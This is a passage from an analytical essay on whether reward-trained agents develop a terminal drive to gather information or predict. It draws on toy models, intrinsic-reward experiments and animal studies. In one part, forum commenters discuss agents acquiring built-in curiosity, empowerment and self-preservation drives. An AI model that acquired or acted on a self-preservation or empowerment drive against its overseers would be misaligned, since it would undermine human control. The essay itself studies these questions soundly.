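Training can act against a drive for information only if that drive lowers reward. In a variant of the two-door example, both doors give the reward in a share *p* of episodes, so looking is useless in those episodes. A sign on the wall shows the agent which kind of episode it is in. An agent with *w* = 0.2 looks every time and always earns 0.9. An agent that uses prediction only as a tool looks only when the token's location matters, so it earns 0.9 in those episodes and 1 in the rest. The agent with the drive therefore earns 0.1*p* less than the other agent per episode on average.

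If *p* is 0.3, the tool averages 0.93 against 0.90, a difference that could readily affect training. If *p* is 0.01, the averages are 0.901 and 0.900. At *p* = 0 they are equal, and training applies no pressure against the drive, however strong. Training also applies no pressure against an agent with *w* = 0.05 at any *p*, because it never takes a useless look. If useless looks come up, reward in this room rules out values of *w* above 0.1 or below −0.4, but it doesn't favor any value in between.

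Varying the penalty for a useless look narrows that range. If the penalty is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent with drive *w* looks whenever the penalty is below *w* and loses *w*/2 on average when it does. Its expected loss per episode is *pw*²/2, which is 0.02*p* at *w* = 0.2 and 0.00125*p* at *w* = 0.05. Halving the drive cuts the loss to a quarter, so the pressure to reduce the drive weakens as the drive shrinks and never quite forces it to zero.

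Without the sign on the wall, always looking would earn 0.9 and always guessing would earn 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so an agent that used prediction purely as a tool would look in every episode as long as *p* was below 0.8. The drive would then not reduce reward, even if most looks were useless. The agent also has to try skipping the look, because otherwise it never finds out that opening a door straight away would have earned 1.

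A similar limit applies to natural selection. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) points out that an organism gains nothing by collecting information with an expected value of zero, and does worse than an ignorant one if collecting it takes energy or time.

Someone who thinks prediction stays a tool can reply that gathering information usually reduces an agent's reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, a look that delays a reward of 1 by one step lowers its discounted value by 0.01, even without an explicit penalty for looking. The Sokoban agents lost reward with every step. A network of limited size also has to use some of its capacity to predict the lamp. Rich environments contain many things, such as lamps and clouds, that an agent could study at length without gaining more reward, so *p* should seldom be zero in them. An agent that trains there for long enough has many chances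 to lose reward through a strong, general drive to predict.

The reply is persuasive against a drive to predict everything, but much less so against a weak drive, or one that is active only where prediction has always been useful. If every window the agent met in training showed something useful, then *p* was zero for windows, whatever it was for lamps. The agent could strongly want to look through windows without losing anything.

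However, a drive doesn't form just because reward doesn't penalize it; something still has to push *w* above zero. Training in the original room strengthens looking, so *w* may not stay at zero, even though an untrained network presumably starts there. The rule "look whenever there is a window" may well be easier to learn than "look when the information adds more reward than looking takes away," and both earn 0.9 in that room. The calculation gives the conditions under which reward would correct a drive. Whether a drive forms when reward neither favors nor penalizes it depends on how the agent learns.

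### Information-seeking from reward alone

If the argument from Good's theorem carries over to trained agents, an agent with no exploration bonus should seek information when it leads to more reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested this in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They proposed that such behavior requires three conditions: the task repeats, so that early discoveries stay useful; the agent has a memory to store them; and training credits actions for rewards that arrive much later.

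One task was a bandit, a set of three slot-machine arms that each paid out with an unknown probability. Each episode was one pull. After each episode, there was a 1/*n* chance that the probabilities would change, so they stayed the same for *n* episodes on average. The other task was a small grid with holes and a goal. Reaching the goal in *t* steps earned a reward of 1/*t*, and each grid also lasted *n* episodes on average.

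Rentschler and Roberts built the agent by retraining the 3-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.2 to estimate the value of each action. Its input was a record of earlier actions, observations and rewards, limited to a certain number of tokens, the units that a language model processes. They trained it on records of random play, so the training data covered all the actions without the agent having to explore. The reward included no bonus for exploring.

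They then varied one condition at a time. The table gives total reward on a scale where 0 is the average for random play and 1 is the reward of an agent that plays the best strategy from the start. The standard agent had *n* = 30, a memory of 1,024 tokens and credit for reward in later episodes.

| Condition | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| *n* = 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
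| *n* = 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| *n* = 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | – |
| No credit for later episodes | No appreciable drop | 0.408 |

In the bandit, the standard agent beat Thompson sampling, an established exploration method that draws a random guess of each arm's payoff from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess. Thompson sampling scored 0.614. Without repetition, or with only 32 tokens of memory, the agent did no better than chance. The gridworld agent needed much more memory because each of its episodes used more tokens.

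Rentschler and Roberts were surprised that their agent still performed well on the bandit task without credit for later episodes. An agent that counts only the reward from the current pull has no reason to try an unfamiliar arm for what it might learn. Yet the agent's choices varied widely at first and settled down as evidence accumulated. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's estimates vary with the details of its record, almost as if it were drawing random guesses, as Thompson sampling does. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and acknowledge that they have no theory to establish it. In the gridworld, where long-run reward is harder to estimate, removing credit for later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

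If the proposed mechanism is correct, the bandit agent gathered information without valuing it as a means or as an end. Variation in its estimates would be enough to make it try different arms. This is another possible explanation for why an agent seems to seek information.

The scores are also less direct evidence of exploration than they appear. At *n* = 1, the arms change after every pull, so the agent can't benefit from what it learns, and every strategy earns the same on average as random play. The bandit score would therefore fall to about zero whether or not the agent stopped exploring. An agent with its memory cut would also score near zero even if it tried every arm, because it would forget the results.

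Records of where the gridworld agents went are more informative. In ten runs on one grid, the share of time steps spent in holes fell from 9.1% in the first three episodes to 0.2% from the eighth episode on, while the share at the goal rose from 0% to 2.1%. The agents gradually reached squares farther from the start. Some runs failed because the agent kept walking into walls or never found the goal. In others, the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, as expected if exploration was a means to the goal. A strong drive for information might have kept the agent exploring, although a weak one would have been hard to detect.

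Rentschler and Roberts seem to have trained a separate agent for each condition. An agent trained at *n* = 1 never had a use for information about the arms, so its behavior shows at most that information-seeking doesn't arise when it doesn't increase reward. An agent trained at *n* = 30 has learned to seek information. Testing whether it would give up reward to keep doing so at *n* = 1 requires running that same agent on a task where seeking information reduces reward.

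## Why a limited agent may do better with a drive to explore or predict

An agent that always calculates correctly how useful information will be does best if it doesn't also value information for its own sake. Real agents often get this calculation wrong, and an added reward for gaining information can make up for the error.

Suppose the agent in the two-door room can plan only one step ahead. It values looking through the window at −0.1, because finding the token comes a step later than it can plan. It values guessing at 0.5, so it guesses and earns 0.5 on average. With a bonus *w* of 0.7 for resolving its uncertainty before it opens a door, it values looking at 0.6, so it looks, opens the right door and earns 0.9. The bonus does no harm in the changed room, where either door gives a reward of 1. The agent opens a door at once there, because 1 is more than 0.6.

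An agent that could plan two steps ahead would look in the first room without a bonus. The bonus helps only because the one-step agent can't plan that far. Researchers have studied this effect by training an agent on one reward and judging it by a separate score.

### The optimal reward problem

Natural selection favors animals that reproduce, yet animals also explore and play. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) explain this by distinguishing fitness from reward. Fitness is a score for an agent's whole life, such as the total amount of food it eats. Reward is the signal the agent learns from while it lives.

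Their framework starts with an agent A, a complete learner whose algorithm and memory are fixed but whose reward function is left open. The agent will live in an environment M, drawn from a probability distribution P. Living there with reward function *r* produces a history *h*, and a fitness function F assigns that history a score. The best reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness:

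r_best = arg max over *r* of E over M ~ P of [E over *h* of F(h)]

One candidate for the reward function *r* is fitness itself, which rewards the agent exactly when its fitness rises. Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that the best reward function does at least as well as this one, as long as the search includes it. It can do better only if an agent learning from fitness alone falls short of the fitness it could have reached. A short life, a poor world model or shallow planning could each cause this shortfall.

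In the first test of the framework, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized the hungry agent for also being thirsty. The best penalty was about 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time but led to lower fitness.

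Water was only a means to fitness, but the best reward function made relief from thirst rewarding in itself. An agent that learned from this reward would have a reason to drink even in a world where thirsty agents could eat. In this framework, something useful to a designer, or to evolution, can become an end for the agent.

### Rewarding an agent for opening empty boxes

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues applied the framework to an activity that resembles play. They placed two boxes in the corners of a six-by-six grid. A closed box could contain food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it on that step. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals.

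The agent used Q-learning, a model-free method that stores an estimate of future reward for each action in each situation. Its reward could depend on whether it had just eaten and on the state of the boxes, but not on its location. The researchers evaluated 54,000 such reward functions under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

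The table gives the best reward function in each condition, next to the best one that depended only on whether the agent had eaten.

| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
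| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, opening a box earns a hungry agent a positive reward. In the step condition, opening a box only reduces the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01. That is still enough for the agent to learn the way to the boxes and keep opening them, because no other action earns a better reward while the boxes are empty. The agent is then ready to eat when food appears. In both conditions, agents with the best reward function ate more over their lives than agents with the best fitness-based reward function.

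The reward for eating also matters. It is larger when both boxes are open, so the agent runs back and forth between them instead of waiting beside one for it to close. With some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less.

The fitness-based agents also explored, but for a different reason. Their value estimates started near zero and they received a small penalty for being hungry, so they soon valued actions they had tried without success below actions they hadn't tried. An agent can therefore keep exploring for a while without being rewarded for it.

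Designers sometimes speed up learning with shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged and lose their influence as the agent learns. A shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped in the step condition only if its influence had lasted until the food arrived. By contrast, the reward for opening boxes in the experiment lasts for life. Singh and colleagues treat such lasting rewards as built in, partly because animals keep exploring under conditions in which a learned secondary reward would lose its effect.

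### Too little planning and too little memory

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied an agent's limits directly. Their agent, drawn as a bird, moves through a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The researchers judge the agent by how many worms it eats.

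In the first experiment, the bird sees the worm and learns a model of the grid, but plans only *d* steps ahead. A meal can be up to eight steps away. A bird with a smaller *d* often finds no reward within reach of its planning and moves at random. The researchers therefore gave it an internal reward, a reward function of its own that could differ from the task reward for eating:

r = β₁ · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

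Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Before weighting, the second term is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. When β₂ is positive, the bird prefers actions it hasn't taken recently in that situation.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the bird doesn't plan, so it moves at random whatever its reward. From depth 8 on, the task reward alone leads to the best possible behavior. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further.

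The second experiment removed the limit on planning but hid the worm until the bird reached it. The bird also kept no record of which corridors it had checked since its last meal. An unbounded agent in the same environment tracked where the worm might be and used those beliefs to plan, much like the ideal agent of Kaelbling and colleagues. Each total below is the average rate multiplied by the 200,000 steps in a run.

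| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Task reward only | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

With only the task reward, the bird did far worse than chance. Its model predicted food wherever it had found food before, and it got stuck acting on these predictions. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions it had not taken recently, which made the bird move through the corridors systematically.

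This bird never stops exploring, because it can't predict where each new worm will appear. Most exploration bonuses are meant to fade as an agent learns its environment, but the best one here lasts for the bird's whole life. The bonus rewards unfamiliar actions rather than prediction. It makes up for the model's bad predictions without improving them, so the model remains useless for finding worms.

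### An agent that avoids what it predicts badly

The third experiment comes closer to a drive to predict. In its setting, the Dark Room, worms appear alternately in the two right-hand corners. A dark room in the middle covers two squares that the bird's location sensor can't tell apart. One move in ten fails and sends the bird in a random direction.

The bird's model assumes that the bird's next location depends only on its current observation and action. That assumption is false in the dark room, where the result of a move depends on which of the two squares the bird is in. More data can't fix this error, because the model has no way to represent which square the bird is in.

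Sorg and colleagues let the internal reward depend on how wrong the model was in each place. After every move, the bird compares the probability it gave an outcome with what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. It keeps a moving average μ of the difference δ:

μ ← μ + 0.1(δ − μ)

It then squares these averages and takes their mean over the three things it models: its location, its hunger and the worm's location. If the model correctly gives each move a one-in-ten chance of failing, the differences cancel out over time and μ stays near zero. The measure therefore responds to mistaken probabilities much more than to randomness.

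The bird's model is inaccurate everywhere at first, so a penalty for error alone might discourage it from learning anything. The reward therefore also includes a novelty term, which is large for actions the bird has rarely tried and shrinks as it repeats them. A search over possible weights produced 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for novelty. With these weights, the bird gets more reward where its model is accurate, so it takes the long way around the dark room.

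With only the task reward, the bird kept entering the dark room and leaving on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. In a second environment, called Windy, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and the model wrongly treats the wind as independent of the worm's location. Sorg and colleagues tested the internal rewards from each environment in the other environment.

| Reward | Dark Room, worms per step | Windy, worms per step |
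|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Task reward only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best internal reward for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best route around the obstacle | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In the Dark Room, the internal reward closed about 99% of the gap between the task reward and the best route around. The same reward closed about 91% of the gap in Windy, for which the researchers had not tuned it. So a general aversion to places the agent models badly can help in more than one environment. An agent that remembered which way it had entered the Dark Room could cross it, which means the last row isn't the limit there, but the researchers didn't report how well such an agent would do.

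The bird's preference for accuracy has a limited strength, like *w* in the two-door example. Suppose μ is 0.5 for the bird's location and zero for the other two parts of the model. The squared error averages 0.25/3, or about 0.083, and the penalty is about 0.08 per step. A worm is worth 0.267, so the bird would still put up with a few steps of bad prediction to get one.

The preference is also narrower than curiosity. The bird satisfies it by staying where its predictions are already accurate, and once the small novelty bonus has faded, it has no reason to learn how the dark room works. The reward for worms keeps the bird moving, whereas an agent that valued only accurate predictions might settle in a place where nothing happens.

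Sorg recommends the opposite for an agent with a different limit. This agent keeps probabilities over the ways its environment might work but lacks the resources to plan for how future observations will change them. A reward proportional to the variance of its beliefs sends it toward what it is unsure of, and Sorg proves that it then explores efficiently. The variance, and so the reward, shrinks as the agent learns.

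An agent should thus seek out what it predicts badly when experience can correct the error, and avoid it otherwise. The variance bonus leads the agent to observations that improve its model. In the dark room, more observations would only confirm that the model is wrong. Random noise is a related problem for curiosity, because an agent that seeks prediction errors may keep watching something it can never predict.

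These experiments show that a preference about prediction can increase task reward when the agent's other limits stay in place. They are weaker evidence that such a preference would arise without help, because the researchers expected model error to matter and included it among the features their search could use. The search set the sign and size of the weight on model error, but it couldn't improve the bird's memory instead.

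### From an explicit reward to a trained network

In all these studies, an outer process chooses a reward function and an inner agent learns or plans with it. Ordinary neural network training has only one explicit reward, which the designer sets, and adjusts the network's weights to increase it. The finished network may produce good actions without having any internal reward.

For the argument to carry over, the network would need its own learner or planner that chooses actions by how much they raise some internal quantity. Training could then adjust this quantity much as the researchers' search adjusted the bird's reward, keeping whatever led to more task reward. The network would also have to face situations too varied for training to store the right action for each one. And its inner process would need a limit that training could correct more easily by adding a bonus than by changing the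 weights in some other way.

This last condition is a weak point. Sorg and colleagues wanted to compare the best limited agent that uses the task reward with the best one that uses any reward. Finding either is intractable, so in most of their experiments they changed only the reward and kept the agent's other settings fixed. That makes an internal reward look more useful than it might be if the other settings could change too. For example, a network trained in the Dark Room might learn to remember which side it entered from, and then it wouldn't need an aversion to the room.

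One of their experiments partly answers this concern. A Q-learning agent had to swing up a two-jointed arm, and the researchers varied how finely it represented the arm's position and speed. Adding a reward for height helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and changing the reward often helped more than changing the resolution. But resolution was the only part of the agent they varied, and training can alter every weight in a network.

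The Sokoban networks are a better guide to what ordinary training can produce. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in them that rank routes without counting the penalty for each step, so training on reward can produce an internal planner whose criterion differs from the reward. But no known part of the criterion in these networks favors better predictions.

Rentschler and Roberts's agents fit the first condition in another way. They could improve at a new task without any change to their weights, possibly because they contained an inner learner with its own reward. But a policy that maps each possible record of earlier pulls and payoffs directly to an action would behave identically, so the scores can't distinguish the two.

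Other researchers have made learning the missing reward part of training. Sorg developed an algorithm that uses gradients to adjust an agent's internal reward during its life, in the direction that would increase the designer's reward. Agents trained this way did better than agents that used the designer's reward directly. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the approach to deep networks. The agent learns from the sum of the task reward and an intrinsic reward, while a second update changes the intrinsic reward to increase the task reward alone. This improved performance on most of the Atari games and simulated robots tested.

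Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, learned reward functions over many lifetimes, which is closer to the evolutionary version of the problem. These reward functions captured knowledge about when to explore and when to use what the agent had found. They also worked for other kinds of learning agent and for environments with changed dynamics.

Gradient-based training can therefore produce a useful drive to explore when it has a reward function to adjust. In both studies, Zheng and his coauthors supplied that reward function as a separate component and trained the policy on its output. Neither study shows that a network without such a component would develop such a drive.

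### When most learning happens in context

A network is more likely to need an inner learner if it has to learn a lot after training. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) considers an agent that learns mostly in context, adapting to its input while its weights stay fixed. He expects this to become common as people run agents for longer and models improve at in-context learning. The agent's behavior might then depend less on gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, and more on "whatever 'intrinsic' drives" the agent has.

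Steinhardt adds that the change could be sudden, because in-context learning is much faster than gradient descent. He acknowledges that talk of drives borders on anthropomorphism but defends it with the example of gathering information. He thinks many agents will probably have a drive to gather information, depending on their training objective.

The argument is right that short and long tasks differ. In a short task, an agent mostly meets situations that training has already shaped its responses to. In a long one, it can learn things its training never covered, and how it uses them depends on the tendencies it acquired in training. But it could still be gathering information only as a means to other goals. An agent that has learned to find out what a task rewards, and to investigate only what is relevant to that, would also gather information early in every unfamiliar task.

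In Rentschler and Roberts's 2025 bandit experiments, agents trained on reward alone learned to explore in context, which supports the behavioral part of Steinhardt's prediction. The experiments didn't test whether the agents had a terminal drive to explore.

In the comments under *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* on LessWrong, an online forum, two readers disagree about how hard such drives would be to avoid. One argues that curiosity and empowerment (a drive to gain influence over what happens next) are "near unavoidable" in artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks). The commenter reasons that the real world, unlike a game with a score, gives an agent almost no explicit reward, so the agent needs another signal to learn from. The commenter adds that both drives are useful for almost any long-term goal.

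The second commenter separates learning during a lifetime from the evolution that built an animal's reward system. The commenter agrees that a blind search over reward functions would probably produce agents with innate curiosity and a drive for self-preservation. But designers can write the reward function themselves instead, and agents usually do fine even with scores that game developers wrote long ago. Designers who want curiosity can add it with a known formula.

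The two commenters mean different things by an unavoidable drive. If rare rewards make learning impossible, designers will add a bonus for curiosity or the agent will fail to learn. Neither outcome shows what happens to an agent that manages to learn from task reward alone. If curiosity helps with nearly every goal, a capable agent has an instrumental reason to be curious, and this instrumental curiosity is what most needs to be distinguished from a terminal drive.

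The second commenter also doubts that curiosity alone would lead to useful knowledge. A curious agent could study the shapes of pebbles, or run an endlessly complicated calculation in its head, and always find new patterns. The commenter would add a drive to pay attention to people. The first commenter replies that empowerment avoids this problem because it directs the agent toward effects on the world. In the experiments on boxes and worms, the best reward functions combined exploration with a reward for food, so neither drive had to guide all of the agent's behavior.

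### Whether the drive should fade

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from an internal reward that differs from the task reward. The benefit should therefore shrink as designers build less limited agents. The planning experiment supports this, since the best internal reward added nothing once the bird could plan eight steps ahead. Singh and colleagues cite a similar view from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. On this view, an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would be fittest if it valued only its descendants, but one that didn't could benefit from valuing intermediate things such as eating.

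However, improving a very limited agent could increase the benefit of a drive to explore before reducing it. A bird that can't plan at all can't use an internal reward, so its first steps of planning make the drive more useful.

Whether an agent is limited also depends on its environment. Eight steps of planning were enough for nine squares, but a larger grid would need more. If agents move on to harder tasks as they improve, they may remain limited relative to those tasks. The second commenter on Steinhardt's post suggests that curiosity might fade once an agent is capable and self-aware enough to see why learning is useful. That would require the agent to judge the value of information well in the tasks it faces, not just better than earlier agents did.

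A drive may persist after it stops being useful. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at every planning depth, rather than testing a shallow planner's best reward in a deep one. Their result shows that a capable agent doesn't need the drive, but leaves open what happens to an agent that already has it.

The one-step agent shows how an old drive can start to reduce reward when an agent's planning improves. Its bonus of 0.7 was harmless in the changed room, where either door gives a reward of 1. Suppose the designer lets the agent plan two steps ahead without changing the bonus. Looking before opening a door is now worth 0.7 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.6 to the agent, and opening a door at once is worth 1. So it looks first, though it doesn't need to, and earns 0.9 instead of 1.

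Further training would correct this if the agent met enough rooms where looking was useless. Nothing would correct it if the designer improved the agent after training had ended, for example by giving it more time to compute before each move, as Guez and colleagues did with their trained Sokoban agents. Such an improvement can remove the limit that made a bonus useful without changing the weights that encode the bonus.

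## How a useful means can keep its value: learned reward, habits and shards

A designer built in the one-step agent's bonus, so it remained after it stopped being useful. Learning can have a similar effect. When an action regularly leads to reward, training attaches value to the action and to the situation it produces, and some of that value can remain after the action stops being useful. Whether this remaining value is a drive depends on how easily it fades and whether the agent would find new ways to reach the same situation.

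### How looking gains value and loses it

Temporal-difference learning moves value backward from reward, one step at a time. Consider a model-free agent in the original two-door room that already opens the right door whenever it knows where the token is. Let V be its estimate for facing the doors informed, and L its estimate for looking through the window. Both start at 0, nothing is discounted, and each correction removes half of the error. In every round in which the agent looks, it updates L when the look leaves it informed, and then V when the reward arrives:

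L ← L + 0.5(−0.1 + V − L)

V ← V + 0.5(1 − V)

On the first look, V is still 0, so the agent registers only the lost 0.1, and L falls to −0.05. Then the agent finds the token and V rises to 0.5. The second look leads to a situation the agent already values at 0.5, so L rises to 0.175 before any door opens. The first two columns of values show how this continues. The last two start from the trained values, V = 1 and L = 0.9, and show what happens if both doors are now empty.

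| Look | V, token present | L, token present | V, doors empty | L, doors empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

After four looks, L is higher than the 0.5 that guessing earns, and the agent begins to prefer looking. Being informed is now a secondary reward. If the agent values being uninformed at 0.5 and being informed at 1, looking immediately produces an error of −0.1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. Many algorithms use that error to strengthen the action just before it, so they reinforce looking before the agent opens a door.

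Psychologists call the loss of value in the last two columns extinction, and it happens because reward no longer follows. A means that has become unnecessary can keep its value much longer than one that has stopped working. In the changed room, where either door gives a reward of 1, looking is just as useless, but reward still follows every look, so V stays at 1 and L at 0.9. Only the estimate for guessing changes. It rises from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94 over three guesses, overtaking looking on the third. An agent that guesses in one round out of 20 needs about 60 rounds to get there, and an agent that never guesses will look forever.

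### Learned motives and built-in ones

Psychologists argued about this kind of stored value long before anyone trained a neural network. Singh and colleagues describe Clark Hull's influential theory, which traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Reducing a need reinforces whatever behavior reduced it. A neutral stimulus that often accompanies this reduction becomes a secondary reinforcer. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a $20 bill. On Hull's view, curiosity must be a learned motive of this kind, and it should fade if exploring stops leading to food, safety or another primary reward.

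In 1937, Gordon Allport proposed that adult motives have "functional autonomy," meaning that they grow out of earlier needs but no longer depend on them. A craftsman may keep working carefully after his income has stopped depending on it, and a retired sailor may still long for the sea. A drive to predict that began as a way of earning reward would be a motive of this kind if it no longer depended on that reward. But such examples are hard to interpret, because a motive that looks autonomous may still have a reward that nobody has noticed. The craftsman, for instance, may take pride in careful work or enjoy other people's respect for it.

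Exploration offered a better test. In 1950, Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without outside reward. Other researchers found that hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach them. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists stopped attributing exploration to secondary reinforcement. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food or comfort, a point Daniel Berlyne emphasized. The opportunity to explore also keeps its appeal without further pairing with a primary reward, while a secondary reinforcer loses its effect unless the pairing continues.

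The persistence of exploration contradicts Hull, but Allport would have expected it. Its early appearance is a problem for both, because a newborn's motive can't have grown out of a long history of reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built the motive in. So although exploration doesn't need outside reward, it is a poor example of functional autonomy.

### Monkeys that prefer to know sooner

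Exploring might still help an animal in ways an experimenter can't see. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, ruled out most of these benefits by offering two macaque monkeys information they couldn't use.

On each trial, a monkey chose between two colored targets by moving its eyes, and a few seconds later it received a big or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One color led to a shape that showed how big the drink would be, and the other led to a shape that gave no information about the size. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative color about 80% of the time and the other almost always, even though doing so got them no more water.

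The monkeys might have enjoyed the water more if they could prepare for it, for instance by tensing their cheek muscles. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second task in which every trial showed an informative shape well before the water arrived. The monkeys could only choose whether to find out immediately or after a delay, and both clearly preferred to find out immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colors, both monkeys switched to the newly informative one, which a fixed habit of choosing one color would not explain.

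The researchers also recorded from 47 presumed dopamine neurons. These cells fire more when an animal's prospects are better than expected, much like the error term in temporal-difference learning. They responded more strongly to the color that signaled information was coming. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger in sessions when the monkey chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44). Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that "the act of prediction has a special status" as something rewarding in itself. They note that neurons predict rewards even in tasks that require no action, and even when predicting does harm, as when an animal refuses a trial because it expects only a small reward.

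Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't explain the preference. Suppose a big drink is worth 1 and a small one 0.2. The informative color leads to a value of 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, or 0.6 on average. The other color leads to a meaningless shape, which leaves the monkey expecting 0.6 as well. Being informed gained value in the two-door room because it led to more reward, but here it doesn't, so the two colors should end up with equal values.

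Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's results don't show why the monkeys prefer the informative color. The monkeys may dislike uncertainty and want to end it early, or they may respond disproportionately to good news. If the pull of a cue grows with the square of its value, the big-drink shape counts for 1 and the small-drink shape for 0.04. Their average is 0.52, against 0.36 for a meaningless shape, so such a monkey would choose the informative color without caring about information for its own sake. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* offers a related explanation, in which an animal enjoys looking forward to a reward and the surprise of learning that the reward is coming increases the enjoyment.

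*Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* reports that monkeys' visual search reflected both a motive to reduce uncertainty and the learned value of cues associated with reward. A first cue told the monkeys that the chance of reward was 0%, 50% or 100%. They could then search three placeholders for a second cue that showed whether they would get the reward, though the outcome came at a fixed time whether they searched or not. The experiment could distinguish the two motives because the second cue only confirmed the reward after a first cue of 100%, but also resolved uncertainty after a first cue of 50%.

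### Whether animals learned this or evolved it

*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that found a preference for unusable information in people, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it yields only a fifth as much food as the alternative. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* measures how much an animal values something by how much reward it will give up to get it. This amount corresponds to *w* in the two-door example, and it would be very large for these birds.

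It is less clear that the birds are seeking information. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons don't seem to seek out cues that only announce bad outcomes, although such cues reduce uncertainty just as well, which favors the good-news explanation. Rats, however, prefer the informative option even when no noticeable signal announces the food. Goldfish showed no preference in the one study that tested them. The researchers suggest that general conditioning, which is common across species, isn't always enough to produce the preference, and that other species may have evolved a special mechanism for reducing uncertainty.

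If so, these animals have an inborn end and learn which colored target leads to it, rather than turning a means into an end. This fits Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka's account, in which the dopamine system treats information as a reward and then trains the animal to seek it. A long history of useful information could in principle have taught the monkeys to value being informed in general. But that value should have declined over repeated sessions in which information brought no extra water, unless it was very slow to extinguish.

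An ordinary reward-trained network has no such inborn signal unless a designer adds one or an outer search over reward functions selects one. The experiments therefore show what a drive for useless information looks like, but not that rewarding an agent for some other task would create one. The good-news explanation might apply to such networks more easily, because it requires only that the learner weigh its own expectations in a distorted way. A network that overestimated its best prospects might also choose early cues that it couldn't use.

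### When the weights stop changing

Extinction requires an agent that is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes optimizing actions from learning what to aim for. After its training cutoff, an agent only optimizes its actions, whereas people and other continual learners do both at once.

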